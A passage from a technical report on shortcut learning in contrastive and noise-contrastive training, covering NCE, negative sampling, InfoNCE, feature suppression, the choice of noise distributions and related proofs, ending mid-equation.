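# Shortcut learning in contrastive and noise-contrastive training

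## Training by contrast and the meaning of a shortcut

Contrastive training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns by distinguishing real examples from artificial ones, or matching pairs from mismatched ones. The data doesn't need to be labeled by hand, because whoever assembles the training set already knows which examples are real and which pairs match. A model that answers correctly has usually learned something about the structure of its data. People use the method because that knowledge can help with later tasks, and they rarely need the answers themselves. In shortcut learning, the model gets the right answers from an easy cue and learns little else.

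One example is SimCLR, a method for training image models that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Two random crops are cut from each photograph, and a neural network, the encoder, turns each crop into a vector. Training adjusts the encoder until crops of the same photograph get similar vectors and crops of different photographs get dissimilar ones. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a lawn, with the head in one crop and the hind legs in the other. The encoder can match these crops without learning anything about dogs, because both contain a mix of browns and greens that few other photographs have. Chen and colleagues pointed out that colour histograms are enough to tell images apart, and conjectured that networks exploit this. They recoloured the crops at random to prevent it. When Grill,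 Strub and colleagues, in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), trained their own copy of SimCLR with random crops as the only variation, its accuracy at recognising objects was 40.3%, against 67.9% with the full recipe.

Encoders of this kind are widely used. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* that models connecting images with text mainly rely on contrastive training, sometimes with other objectives added. One model they examine is CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions and can then retrieve one from the other. Statisticians use the same methods for other purposes, such as fitting the parameters of a scientific simulator to observations, and noise-contrastive objectives originated in statistics.

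### Separating data from noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, wanted to fit probability densities that were too hard to normalise, not to learn features for later tasks. A function that takes high values on likely inputs and low values on unlikely ones is often easy to write down. Turning it into a probability density requires dividing it by its total over all possible inputs, called the partition function. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, note that finding this total numerically can take too much computation with as few as four or five dimensions.

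Leaving out the partition function doesn't work either. Their example is a bell curve of unknown width. Without the division, a wider curve is higher at every data point, so an infinitely wide curve fits any data best. Dividing by the partition function prevents this because the partition function grows with the width.

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) gets round this by treating the scale of the density as one more number to learn, and by learning it through classification. For every real example the method draws $k$ samples from a noise distribution $p_n$ whose formula is known, and a classifier must say which are which. In the notation of this section, the loss is

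$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_d}\big[\log h(x)\big] - k\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_n}\big[\log(1-h(y))\big], \qquad h(u)=\frac{p_m(u)}{p_m(u)+k\,p_n(u)}.$$

$p_d$ is the unknown density of the data, $p_m$ is the model of that density, including the learned scale, and $h(u)$ is the probability that the example $u$ is real. Suppose $k=5$ and real examples are three times as dense as noise at some point. Of every eight examples that land there, three are real, so the correct value is $h=3/8$. Since $k$ and $p_n$ are known, this value fixes the model's density at three times $p_n$.

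The loss also limits the model's scale. Under maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a density, a free scale would grow without limit, because a larger one always makes the data look more probable. In NCE, a larger scale raises $h$ on both the real examples and the noise, and the higher values on the noise increase the second term of the loss. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, proved that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the only optimum is the true data density, as long as the noise can produce everything the data can. At that optimum, the model integrates to one without a separate constraint.

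Language modelling had a form of the same difficulty, because a neural model that predicts the next word has to score every word in its vocabulary to turn one score into a probability. *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models* (Mnih and Teh, 2012) used a few noise words in training instead of the whole vocabulary, while still estimating probabilities. On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, this cut training time by more than a factor of ten without affecting the quality of the models.

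Mikolov and colleagues dropped that aim a year later, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), one of the papers behind the word2vec software. Their Skip-gram model gives each word a vector and trains it to predict the words nearby. Nobody planned to use the predictions. Only the vectors mattered, so the team felt free to simplify NCE for as long as the vectors stayed good. For a word $w$ with a neighbour $o$, and $k$ words $n_1,\dots,n_k$ drawn from the noise distribution, the loss they called negative sampling is

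$$L_{\text{NEG}} = -\log\sigma(u_o\cdot v_w) - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-u_{n_i}\cdot v_w), \qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The vectors $v$ represent words as centres, and the vectors $u$ represent words as neighbours. The task is still to decide whether each word is a real neighbour or a random word. Negative sampling replaces the term $k\,p_n(u)$ in the denominator of $h$ with 1 for every word, common or rare, so the program still needs samples from the noise but no longer needs their probabilities.

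This simplification means that the scores no longer give probabilities. A word that appears often in the noise gets a lower score than an equally frequent neighbour that rarely appears in it. Dyer (2014) wrote *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* to clear up confusion between the two methods, which look nearly identical when written out. He concluded that NCE is a general way to estimate parameters, unbiased in the limit of large samples, whereas negative sampling is a family of binary classifiers that is useful for learning word representations but unsuitable as a general estimator.

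### Picking one item out of many

In 2018, van den Oord and colleagues introduced InfoNCE, the loss that most later work builds on. It replaces the separate yes-or-no questions with one multiple-choice question. The model receives a reference example (the anchor), one example that matches it (the positive) and others that don't (the negatives), and has to pick the positive.

Feeney and Hughes (2023), in *SINCERE*, set out how this follows from NCE. Suppose a set holds exactly one item drawn from the distribution of things that match the anchor, and all the rest come from a noise distribution. For each item, take the ratio of its density under the first distribution to its density under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given item is the match equals its ratio divided by the sum of everybody's ratios. InfoNCE puts a learned score in place of each ratio, and the loss is the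 negative logarithm of the resulting probability:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right].$$

The encoder $f$ maps every input to a vector of length one, so the dot product of two vectors measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The anchor is $x$, the positive is $x^+$, and the $m$ negatives are the $x_i^-$. SimCLR takes its negatives from the rest of the batch, so in a batch of 8,192 photographs, each pair has 16,382 negatives.

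If an encoder scores all the candidates as equally similar to the anchor, the loss is $\log(m+1)$, which is about 9.7 with SimCLR's largest batch. A cue that rules out 99% of the negatives, but doesn't help with the rest, lowers the loss to about 5.1, whatever kind of cue it is.

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. If one negative has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and another has 0.5, the closer one weighs about one and a half times as much in the sum at a temperature of 1, and about 55 times as much at 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates training on hard negatives, the ones that most resemble the anchor.

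Adding the same amount to all of an anchor's scores doesn't change the InfoNCE loss, because the amount cancels between numerator and denominator. It does change the loss in the binary form. The cancellation is useful for conditional models, such as the probability of a word given its context, because each context has its own normalising constant. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares binary and ranking versions of NCE for such models, and proves that the ranking version arrives at the right parameters under weaker assumptions.

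The binary form came back all the same. Chen and colleagues had already listed a logistic loss among the alternatives to their own:

$$-\log\sigma\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau\big)-\log\sigma\big(-f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau\big).$$

Apart from the temperature and the unit-length vectors, this is negative sampling with one negative. SigLIP, an image-and-text model that Google researchers published in 2023, uses a loss of this type. It classifies every combination of an image and a caption in the batch separately, as matching or not.

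### Densities and features

Of these objectives, only NCE, in its binary or ranking version, estimates a density, and it can do so only because its formula includes the noise probabilities. Gutmann and colleagues explain that the classifier learns how the data differ from the reference, so the data density can be recovered only if the reference density is known. Negative sampling, InfoNCE in its usual role and the SigLIP loss produce features. Their scores carry information about how much more likely a pair is as a match than as a chance combination, but their users discard the scores and keep the encoder.

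This changes what counts as a training failure. Someone who uses NCE to model images is trying to estimate the true density. If the classifier relies on one easy cue and ignores everything else that separates data from noise, the estimated density is wrong by the method's own standard. An encoder has no such target, because there is no true vector for a photograph of a dog. Two encoders may match crops equally well while one records the animal's shape and the other its colour, and the loss does not favour either one.

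So researchers judge encoders with a separate test, usually linear readout. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its output with labelled examples, and report the classifier's accuracy on new examples. The SimCLR percentages above were measured this way. In SimCLR, a small extra network called the projection head compresses the encoder's output from 2,048 numbers to 128, and the loss compares these shorter vectors. The team discards the projection head after training and tests the encoder's output instead, because it works better for later tasks.

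Readout accuracy needs to be compared with that of an untrained network. Grill and colleagues got 1.4% on the ImageNet object classes from a network with random weights, so 67.9% on the same classes is evidence of a great deal of learning. Colour has a much higher baseline. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, found that an untrained encoder already gives high linear readout accuracy on colour in simple synthetic images. Training may therefore contribute very little to a trained encoder's high accuracy on colour.

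### Shortcuts and suppressed features

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that shortcut learning still has no agreed formal definition, and they list three in use. The first defines a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the data change. The second includes any feature whose connection with the label is not causal. The third includes features that small adversarial changes to the input can overturn.

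These definitions fit ordinary classifiers, which have a label they ought to predict, but they fit contrastive training badly. The only label in contrastive training is "same photograph" or "different photograph", and colour is good evidence for that label, even with new photographs. Relying on colour therefore causes no failure until somebody uses the encoder for another purpose. Bleeker and colleagues adopt a definition for contrastive models that takes this into account, in which a shortcut is an easily learned feature that minimises the training loss but is not necessarily sufficient for the task the model is later evaluated on. The word has that meaning in the rest of this report.

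A shortcut may do harm through feature suppression, in which the encoder uses some of the input features that would help solve the training task and drops the others from its output. Robinson and colleagues define this precisely. They assume that a handful of underlying features, such as colour, shape and texture, generate each image and vary independently of one another. To examine colour, they fix it to red, let the other features vary at random, and consider where the encoder's outputs fall on the unit sphere. They then do the same for blue.

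Let $S$ be the feature or group of features in question, $z^S$ a value of $S$, and $\mu(\cdot\mid z^S)$ the distribution of the encoder's outputs when $S$ has that value and everything else varies.

- The encoder *suppresses* $S$ if $\mu(\cdot\mid z^S)=\mu(\cdot\mid \bar z^S)$ for every pair of values $z^S,\bar z^S$.
- The encoder *distinguishes* $S$ if $\mu(\cdot\mid z^S)$ and $\mu(\cdot\mid \bar z^S)$ have disjoint support for every pair of different values, meaning that the two sets of outputs never overlap.

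An encoder whose outputs for red and blue partly overlap falls between these two extremes and holds some, but not all, of the information about colour.

A low linear readout score for colour is a reason to suspect that the encoder suppresses colour, but it doesn't prove it. If an encoder suppresses colour, no classifier can recover the colour from its output better than chance. But a linear classifier can also score poorly when the encoder distinguishes colour perfectly, because the output may represent colour in a form that no straight boundary can separate.

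The assumption that features are independent is also strong. In real photographs, bananas are mostly yellow and lawns mostly green, so an encoder that recorded only colour would still contain some information about the objects. Complete suppression in the formal sense is therefore better studied in synthetic images, where the experimenter controls each feature. On natural data, the practical question is how much information about a feature the encoder has lost.

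The definition describes a finished encoder and does not specify what caused the suppression. A shortcut can cause it, but so can deliberate design, as when training uses random recolouring to make the encoder discard colour. A shortcut also does not always lead to suppression, since an encoder may match crops by colour and still learn shape.

### Spurious relative to what use

Whether a cue is "spurious", as writers on shortcuts often call it, depends on the later use as well as the cue. Colour is a shortcut when the task is to recognise dogs in photographs, but a shop matching paint to a photograph of a customer's wall needs the colour and should ignore the shape of the furniture. The crop-matching encoder that did so badly on ImageNet might work fairly well for the shop, and the version with random recolouring would probably work less well.

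*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a shortcut relative to the deployment, though for ordinary prediction and not for contrastive training. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the target beyond what the core part provides, but in deployment it adds none. The same piece of input can therefore move from one part to the other if the deployment changes.

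An example comes from their own work on programs that predict which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given problem. Some algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values does not change how they behave. Others use the values themselves. Information about scale is therefore irrelevant to predicting the performance of the first group, but may well be needed for the second.

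Calling a cue a shortcut requires naming the task it fails. A team can do that if it trains an encoder for one known purpose, but not if it releases the encoder for general use and cannot foresee every later task. It still has to decide which cues to treat as shortcuts when it picks its augmentations, the random changes that produce two views of the same input. If it uses random recolouring, for example, it assumes that later users will seldom need colour information from the encoder.

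## How the choice of noise decides what must be learned

Augmentations determine what two matching views have in common. The negatives matter just as much, because a model only has to learn what separates positives from negatives. This is clearest in NCE, where a short calculation gives the score a perfect classifier would assign to each input.

### The perfect classifier

Imagine a classifier flexible enough to give every possible input its own probability of being real. There are $k$ noise samples for every real example, so an input $u$ turns up as a real example in proportion to $p_d(u)$ and as noise in proportion to $k\,p_n(u)$. The part of the NCE loss that depends on the answer at $u$ is

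$$-p_d(u)\log h(u)-k\,p_n(u)\log\big(1-h(u)\big).$$

The derivative with respect to $h(u)$ is zero at only one value, which is the minimum:

$$h^*(u)=\frac{p_d(u)}{p_d(u)+k\,p_n(u)}.$$

Classifiers usually compute a score first and turn it into a probability afterwards. The score is the logarithm of the odds, and here it equals

$$s^*(u)=\log\frac{h^*(u)}{1-h^*(u)}=\log\frac{p_d(u)}{p_n(u)}-\log k.$$

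The perfect score is therefore the log density ratio plus a constant. Gutmann and colleagues point out that this form does not have to be built into the classifier, because it follows from the logistic loss. Training needs only samples from the two distributions.

Now split the input into a property $a$ and everything else, $b$. The density ratio splits too:

$$\frac{p_d(a,b)}{p_n(a,b)}=\frac{p_d(b)}{p_n(b)}\cdot\frac{p_d(a\mid b)}{p_n(a\mid b)}.$$

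If $a$ has the same distribution in data and noise for every value of $b$, the second factor is 1 and $a$ drops out of the score. Matching only the overall distributions of $a$ isn't always enough. Suppose the noise consists of real sentences with their words in random order. Real and noise sentences then have the same lengths, so length alone can't distinguish them. But word order gives more evidence in a long sentence than in a short one, so the perfect score still depends on length.

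A property that data and noise share drops out of the ratio of their densities. This does no harm to density estimation, because multiplying the ratio by the known noise density restores the property. An encoder has no such way to recover it, and nothing in the loss makes the encoder keep it.

The same formula implies that the perfect score depends on every property that differs between data and noise, however slightly, so a classifier that ignores one has a higher loss. An NCE model that can represent the true density therefore cannot rely on a shortcut at its optimum, given unlimited data. (InfoNCE encoders have no such guarantee, because very different encoders can reach the same minimum.) In practice the data are limited, the model is often too small, and training may end far from the optimum, any of which can lead to shortcuts.

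### Word frequency as a cue

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, did this calculation for the negative sampling in word2vec. They assumed vectors long enough for every pair of words to have its own score, and noise words drawn according to their frequency in the text. The best score for a word $w$ and a neighbour $o$ is then

$$u_o\cdot v_w=\log\frac{P(o\mid w)}{P(o)}-\log k.$$

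The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, a measure of association that linguists had used for decades. For NCE, whose formula already contains the noise probabilities, they found that the scores approach the log probability of a word given its context, up to a constant.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the noise. For the words that appear near *infection*, it compares noise words drawn according to their frequency with noise words drawn uniformly from a 50,000-word vocabulary.

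| Word | Probability near *infection* | Overall frequency | Ratio with word-frequency noise | Ratio with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 3,000 |
| penicillin | 0.0012 | 0.00001 | 120 | 60 |

With word-frequency noise, "penicillin" scores much higher than "the", which is about as common in this context as anywhere else. Uniform noise reverses the order because the scores then also reflect how common each word is overall. "The" is 2,500 times as common in English as in the uniform noise, and the context multiplies that ratio by only 1.2. "Penicillin" is half as common in English as in the noise, and the context multiplies that ratio by 120. A model trained against uniform noise could therefore lower its loss a great deal by learning one number per word, its frequency, and ignoring the context.

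The word2vec team used an intermediate distribution, drawing noise words in proportion to their counts raised to the power 3/4, which makes rare words more common in the noise than in the text. In the example, this leaves the ratio for "penicillin" about 12 times that for "the", compared with 100 times with plain frequencies, so the scores still reflect overall frequency to some extent. Levy and Goldberg note that this noise gave somewhat better results on some tests of word meaning, so cancelling a cue completely is not necessarily best for later use.

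Real word vectors are also too short to give every pair the right score. The vocabulary in their experiments had 189,533 words from English Wikipedia, which make about 36 billion pairs, while vectors of 1,000 numbers provide fewer than 400 million adjustable values. Some scores have to be wrong, and a wrong score adds more to the training loss when the pair occurs often, so training sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs to fit frequent ones.

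With one noise word per real neighbour, the trained word2vec vectors fell short of the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% when they had 100 numbers each, and by 7.4% when they had 1,000. This gap is not clearly a defect, because word2vec did better on analogy questions ("man is to king as woman is to what?") than vectors from a factorisation that weights all pairs equally. Levy and Goldberg conjecture that word2vec did better because it gives frequent pairs more weight.

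### A weak cue beside a strong one

A strong cue can remove most of the incentive to learn a weak one, even though the perfect classifier uses both. Suppose half of the examples are real, and two cues each point to "real" or "noise". Cue A is correct 99% of the time and cue B 70%, and the two are independent within each class. The log density ratio is then the sum of ±4.60 from A and ±0.85 from B. B contributes the same amount whether or not the classifier already uses A.

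Learning B reduces the loss much less when the classifier already uses A. Without either cue, the average loss is 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). B alone lowers it to 0.611, a gain of 0.082. A alone lowers it to 0.0560, and adding B then lowers it only to 0.0527, a gain of 0.0034, which is about 25 times smaller. With both cues, the classifier follows A whenever they disagree, so B never changes a decision and only lowers the classifier's confidence in those cases from 99% to 97.7%.

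This matters for optimisation because the initial gradient on B's weight in a logistic classifier shrinks by the same factor of about 25, from 0.2 to 0.008. It also matters when data is limited, because the evidence that B is useful accumulates at 0.0034 nats per example, and a learner needs roughly 25 times as many examples to distinguish it from chance. If training also penalises complexity, and the penalty for using B exceeds 0.0034 nats, the total loss is lower without B.

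The choice of noise can restore the incentive to learn cue B. If cue A has the same distribution in the noise as in the data, it drops out of the score, and B is worth 0.082 nats again. With real data, cue A is hard to identify.

### When data and noise are too far apart

Photographs differ from simple noise in thousands of small ways, which together can separate the two even better than cue A does. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that when the two are this easy to separate, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the density ratio poorly. They called this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared once the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log density ratio over real examples, went above about 20 nats. In high dimensions the divergence can easily reach hundreds of nats.

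When the gap between data and noise is 20 nats, the probability density of a typical real example is about 500 million times as high under the data as under the noise. Suppose a classifier gives such an example a score of 10 instead of 20, with equal numbers of real and noise examples. The estimated ratio is too small by a factor of 22,000, but the loss on that example is still below 0.00005 nats, so training does very little to correct the error.

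Rhodes and colleagues tested whether a shortage of samples is enough to cause this. To rule out other causes, they used a model of the right form with a single unknown parameter, which they could find by trying a grid of values. The data came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millionth, and the noise from one with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 samples from each curve, the estimate was still far off. The ratio of data density to noise density matters most where the data lie, and noise samples almost never land there. Of 10,000 noise samples, the expected number within one millionth of the centre is 0.008. Over the range they plotted, the number of samples had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

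Changing how the inputs are represented doesn't help either. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out that any reversible transformation of the inputs leaves the density ratio unchanged.

The remedy that Rhodes and colleagues proposed is to cross the gap in small steps. They construct a chain of intermediate distributions $q_0,q_1,\dots,q_J$, with the data at one end ($q_0=p_d$) and the noise at the other ($q_J=p_n$), and write the ratio as a product:

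$$\frac{p_d(x)}{p_n(x)}=\frac{q_0(x)}{q_1(x)}\cdot\frac{q_1(x)}{q_2(x)}\cdots\frac{q_{J-1}(x)}{q_J(x)}.$$

Each factor has its own classifier, trained to separate two neighbours in the chain. Because the neighbours are similar, the task is hard and the classifier has to estimate the ratio accurately. The intermediate samples are blends of a real example and a noise example in gradually changing proportions. For discrete data, parts of the real example are instead replaced one at a time with parts of the noise example.

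On the two bell curves, telescoping did better with 100 samples than the single classifier did with 100,000. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the benefit of telescoping depended on the noise. With Gaussian noise, one of the more conservative estimates was 1.99 bits per dimension (lower is better) for ordinary NCE and 1.35 for telescoping. Noise from a neural density model already fitted to the digits removed most of the problem, and the two methods were almost equal, at 1.10 and 1.09.

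They also trained an encoder on pairs of grids of handwritten characters. In a matching pair, each character in the second grid was the letter that follows the one in the same position in the first. They then used linear readout to test whether the encoder had recorded every character or had taken a shortcut and recorded only some. As the grids grew from four characters to nine, methods with a single ratio lost between 20 and 60% in accuracy. These included contrastive predictive coding, for which van den Oord and colleagues had introduced InfoNCE. Telescoping lost only about 3% and stayed above 97%.

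The density-ratio formula suggests why. Neighbours in this chain differed in one grid position. If the characters in different positions are independent, the terms for all the other positions cancel, and the classifier can succeed only by recording the character in the position that differs. A single classifier for the whole grid can reject most wrong partners after checking a few characters. This result is strong evidence that the choice of contrast can force an encoder to learn more features, but the experimenters knew in advance where the characters were, and photographs aren't divided into independent parts like this.

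In telescoping, each classifier trains on its own part of the chain, but the final product applies all of them to the same input. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this mismatch but thought it needed more analysis. The blending method also affected the results. In one MNIST setting, blending the pixels directly gave 1.33 bits per dimension, while blending in a way that accounted for the noise distribution gave 1.23.

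### Losses that are almost flat

Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) proved in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* that unlimited data would not solve every problem, even in a very simple case. The data and noise are one-dimensional bell curves with variance 1 and centres a distance $R$ apart, and the model has to find the centre of the data. Training starts with the model equal to the noise, where the loss is $\log 2$. The lowest possible loss is within a factor of two of $e^{-R^2/8}$.

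For $R=10$ that is roughly 0.000004. By their formula, a model that is off by 0.1 has a loss only about 0.0000004 above the minimum. The loss surface is almost flat for a long way around the right answer, so the number of steps gradient descent needs with ordinary step sizes grows exponentially with $R^2$. Newton's method has a similar problem. It makes larger steps by dividing the gradient by the curvature, which is also tiny, but the usual rule for its step size depends on the ratio between the smallest and largest curvature anywhere on the surface, and this ratio is exponentially small too. Liu and colleagues note that their proofs cover only standard step sizes and that a cleverer schedule might work.

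Their own fix changes both the optimiser and the loss. Normalised gradient descent uses the direction of the gradient but always takes a step of the same length, so a tiny gradient no longer means a tiny step. For the two bell curves this alone reduces the number of steps from exponential to polynomial in $R$. For a wider class of distributions, the exponential families, they also replace the logarithmic loss with

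$$L_{\text{eNCE}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_d}\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{p_n(x)}{p_m(x)}}\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_n}\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{p_m(y)}{p_n(y)}}\right].$$

This loss has the same minimum as NCE, at $p_m=p_d$, but the surface around it is more even. With both changes, the number of steps needed is provably polynomial. In tests with a fixed number of updates, normalised steps clearly beat ordinary ones on Gaussians and on MNIST, and the new loss improved the Gaussian results further. The new loss can be numerically unstable when data and noise are far apart, which is when it is most needed.

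Another way to counter the flatness is to increase the weight of the noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen had already shown that the number of noise samples can make up for a poor noise distribution: as $k$ grows without limit, the accuracy of the estimate stops depending on which distribution they come from. Drawing so many samples is expensive. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, keep the number of samples fixed and multiply the weight of the noise by a factor $M$, using the NCE loss with $M$ in place of $k$. Each input's contribution to the gradient then contains the factor

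$$\frac{M}{M+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_m(x)}{p_n(x)}.$$

Where the model's density is a million times the noise density, this factor is about one millionth in ordinary NCE with $M=1$, so the input contributes almost nothing to the gradient. With $M$ equal to a million, the factor is one half. As $M$ grows further, it approaches 1 everywhere, and the gradient becomes that of maximum likelihood. For exponential families, a large enough $M$ and normalised steps again give a polynomial guarantee.

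A larger weight $M$ brings the average gradient closer to maximum likelihood, but it can also magnify the random error from having few noise samples. Yu and colleagues found that results improve and then get worse as $M$ rises. They predict that the best value is at most 1 to 10 times the square root of the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, the limit is between 100 and 1,000, which is much smaller than the ratios in a density chasm. To reduce the random error, they combined the method with telescoping or with a penalty on extreme ratios. They report image generators that match or surpass the best existing ones with up to half the training, but these additions may explain part of that result.

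### Noise that matches the mean and covariance

Gutmann and Hyvärinen advised choosing noise that is similar to the data in some respect, such as covariance. They worried that if the noise were very different, classification would be too easy and the system would not have to learn much about the structure of the data. A common choice is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data.

Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) proved in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* that Gaussian noise can fail badly even when it matches the data's mean and variance. In their example, the coordinates of the data are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The data differs from Gaussian noise only in the shape of each coordinate's density, which falls off as $e^{-x^4/\sigma^4}$ instead of $e^{-x^2/2}$. The two are hard to tell apart in a single coordinate, where one measure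 of overlap, which is 1 for identical distributions, is about 0.99.

The overlaps of independent coordinates multiply, so with 1,000 coordinates the total overlap is about 0.00007, and data and noise are again easy to separate. The loss is exponentially flat near its optimum, as with the two distant bell curves. Lee and colleagues also showed that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. On a realistic sample, the minimum of the loss is in the wrong place, so a better optimiser doesn't help. They conclude that successful NCE needs more complex noise distributions, which agrees with the MNIST results, where ordinary NCE worked well only against the fitted neural model. This constructed example shows that matching two summary statistics can leave a very easy classification task, though it doesn't imply that every data set is this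 bad.

### The best noise is not the data

Noise with the same distribution as the data works reasonably well, though it is not necessarily ideal. Gutmann and Hyvärinen showed that, for a normalised model, such noise gives a squared error $1+1/k$ times that of maximum likelihood, where $k$ is the number of noise samples per real example. The error is therefore twice as large with one noise sample per real example and 1.1 times as large with ten.

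Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, showed that other noise can do better. They fixed the total number of samples, real and noise together, and looked for the noise that minimises the error in the model's parameters when that number is large. When nearly all the samples are noise, or when the noise is already very close to the data, the answer is

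$$p_n^{\text{opt}}(x)\propto p_d(x)\,\big\|I^{-1}g(x)\big\|.$$

The vector $g(x)$ describes how much the log density at $x$ changes for small changes in the parameters, and $I$ is the Fisher information matrix, which here puts the parameters on a common scale. The best noise is therefore concentrated where the data are common and the density is sensitive to the parameters.

For the variance of a Gaussian, the formula puts no noise exactly one standard deviation from the centre. A slightly wider curve and a slightly narrower one have the same height there, so noise at that point would give no information about the width. If the noise must also be Gaussian, its best variance is 3.84 times that of the data, making it almost twice as wide. The usual equal split of noise and data is optimal when the noise has the same distribution as the data, but for most other noise in the experiments the best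 share of noise was less than half. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also finds that the optimal noise for Gaussian data is highly non-Gaussian, and that the formula remains useful well outside the limits for which it was derived.

So making the classification as hard as possible is not quite the right aim, even for density estimation. The formula is difficult to use because it contains the unknown data density, and Chehab and colleagues tested it only on bell curves with one unknown parameter. It also concerns the error of a density model, not the quality of features. Negatives with the same distribution as the positives would be the worst possible choice for training an encoder. The density ratio would be 1 everywhere, no property would distinguish positives from negatives, and an encoder that mapped all inputs to the same vector would already be optimal. Choosing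 hard negatives for encoders is therefore a separate problem, which a later section on remedies covers.

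## Why a contrastive loss can be low while features are missing

An encoder may lack a feature because the loss can be minimised without it, in which case training for longer or with a better optimiser will not fix the problem. An encoder may also lack a feature that would lower the loss, because gradient descent tends to find encoders without it. In that case, the architecture and the optimiser matter a great deal.

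### Encoders that reach the minimum

With an unlimited number of negatives, and after removing constants, the InfoNCE loss splits into two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb E\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2+\mathbb E_{x^+}\log\mathbb E_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}.$$

The left-hand term, called alignment, is zero when the encoder gives both views of an image the same vector. The right-hand term, called uniformity, is lowest when the vectors of different images cover the unit sphere evenly, as Wang and Isola proved in 2020. Neither term depends on which properties of an image the encoder uses to place its vector.

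Robinson and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, for each feature, there is one encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the minimum of the loss. They assume that the features are independent, as in their definition of suppression, and that each is drawn uniformly from a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. They also assume that augmentations never make two different images look identical, so every view still determines the original features, and that the encoder can be any function.

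The proof only needs to construct the two encoders. The first outputs only an image's colour. Both views have the same underlying colour, so the alignment term is zero, and colours are uniformly distributed on the sphere, so the uniformity term is at its minimum. This encoder distinguishes colour and suppresses shape. The second outputs only shape, so it distinguishes shape and suppresses colour, with exactly the same loss.

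The proposition depends heavily on the assumption of uniform features. A colour that can be any point on a sphere has infinitely many values, so no two images share one and colour alone identifies the image. Its values also fill the encoder's whole output space. A feature with two values, such as indoors or outdoors, can't identify an image, and an encoder that recorded only that feature would send all images to two points, leaving its uniformity term far from the minimum. So the proposition covers cues that vary finely from image to image, as colour histograms do, but not coarse ones.

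Proposition 2 concerns a set of features $S$ whose values are the same for the anchor, the positive and all the negatives within each comparison, but may change between comparisons. Under the same assumptions about the features and the number of negatives, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses $S$. If $S$ is colour, for example, the loss is lowest when the outputs for red images cover the whole sphere evenly and the outputs for blue images do too. The outputs for red and blue images then have the same distribution, which is the definition of suppression.

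A feature may therefore go missing under Proposition 1 and must go missing under Proposition 2. Together, the propositions suggest that training with hard negatives can replace one feature with another. If the negatives all have the anchor's colour, the encoder has to use something else to pick the positive, but the loss no longer rewards it for keeping colour. Robinson and colleagues developed implicit feature modification to avoid this exchange.

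### When further features add nothing

Proposition 1 is consistent with the density-ratio formula, even though the formula makes the perfect score depend on every property that differs between positives and negatives. Shape is one of these properties, since the positive has the anchor's shape and most negatives don't. But the ratio for a candidate is the product of a factor for its colour and a factor for its shape given its colour. If matching images always have the same colour, a candidate with a different colour has a colour factor of zero, so its ratio is zero whatever its shape. Shape therefore affects the answer only among candidates with the anchor's colour. When no negative happens to share that colour, colour alone identifies the positive.

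With a finite number of candidates there is another way to see this. The model has to name one candidate out of $K$, and the answer to such a question carries at most $\log K$ of information. The loss obeys a matching bound,

$$I(x;x^+)\;\ge\;\log K-L_{\text{InfoNCE}},$$

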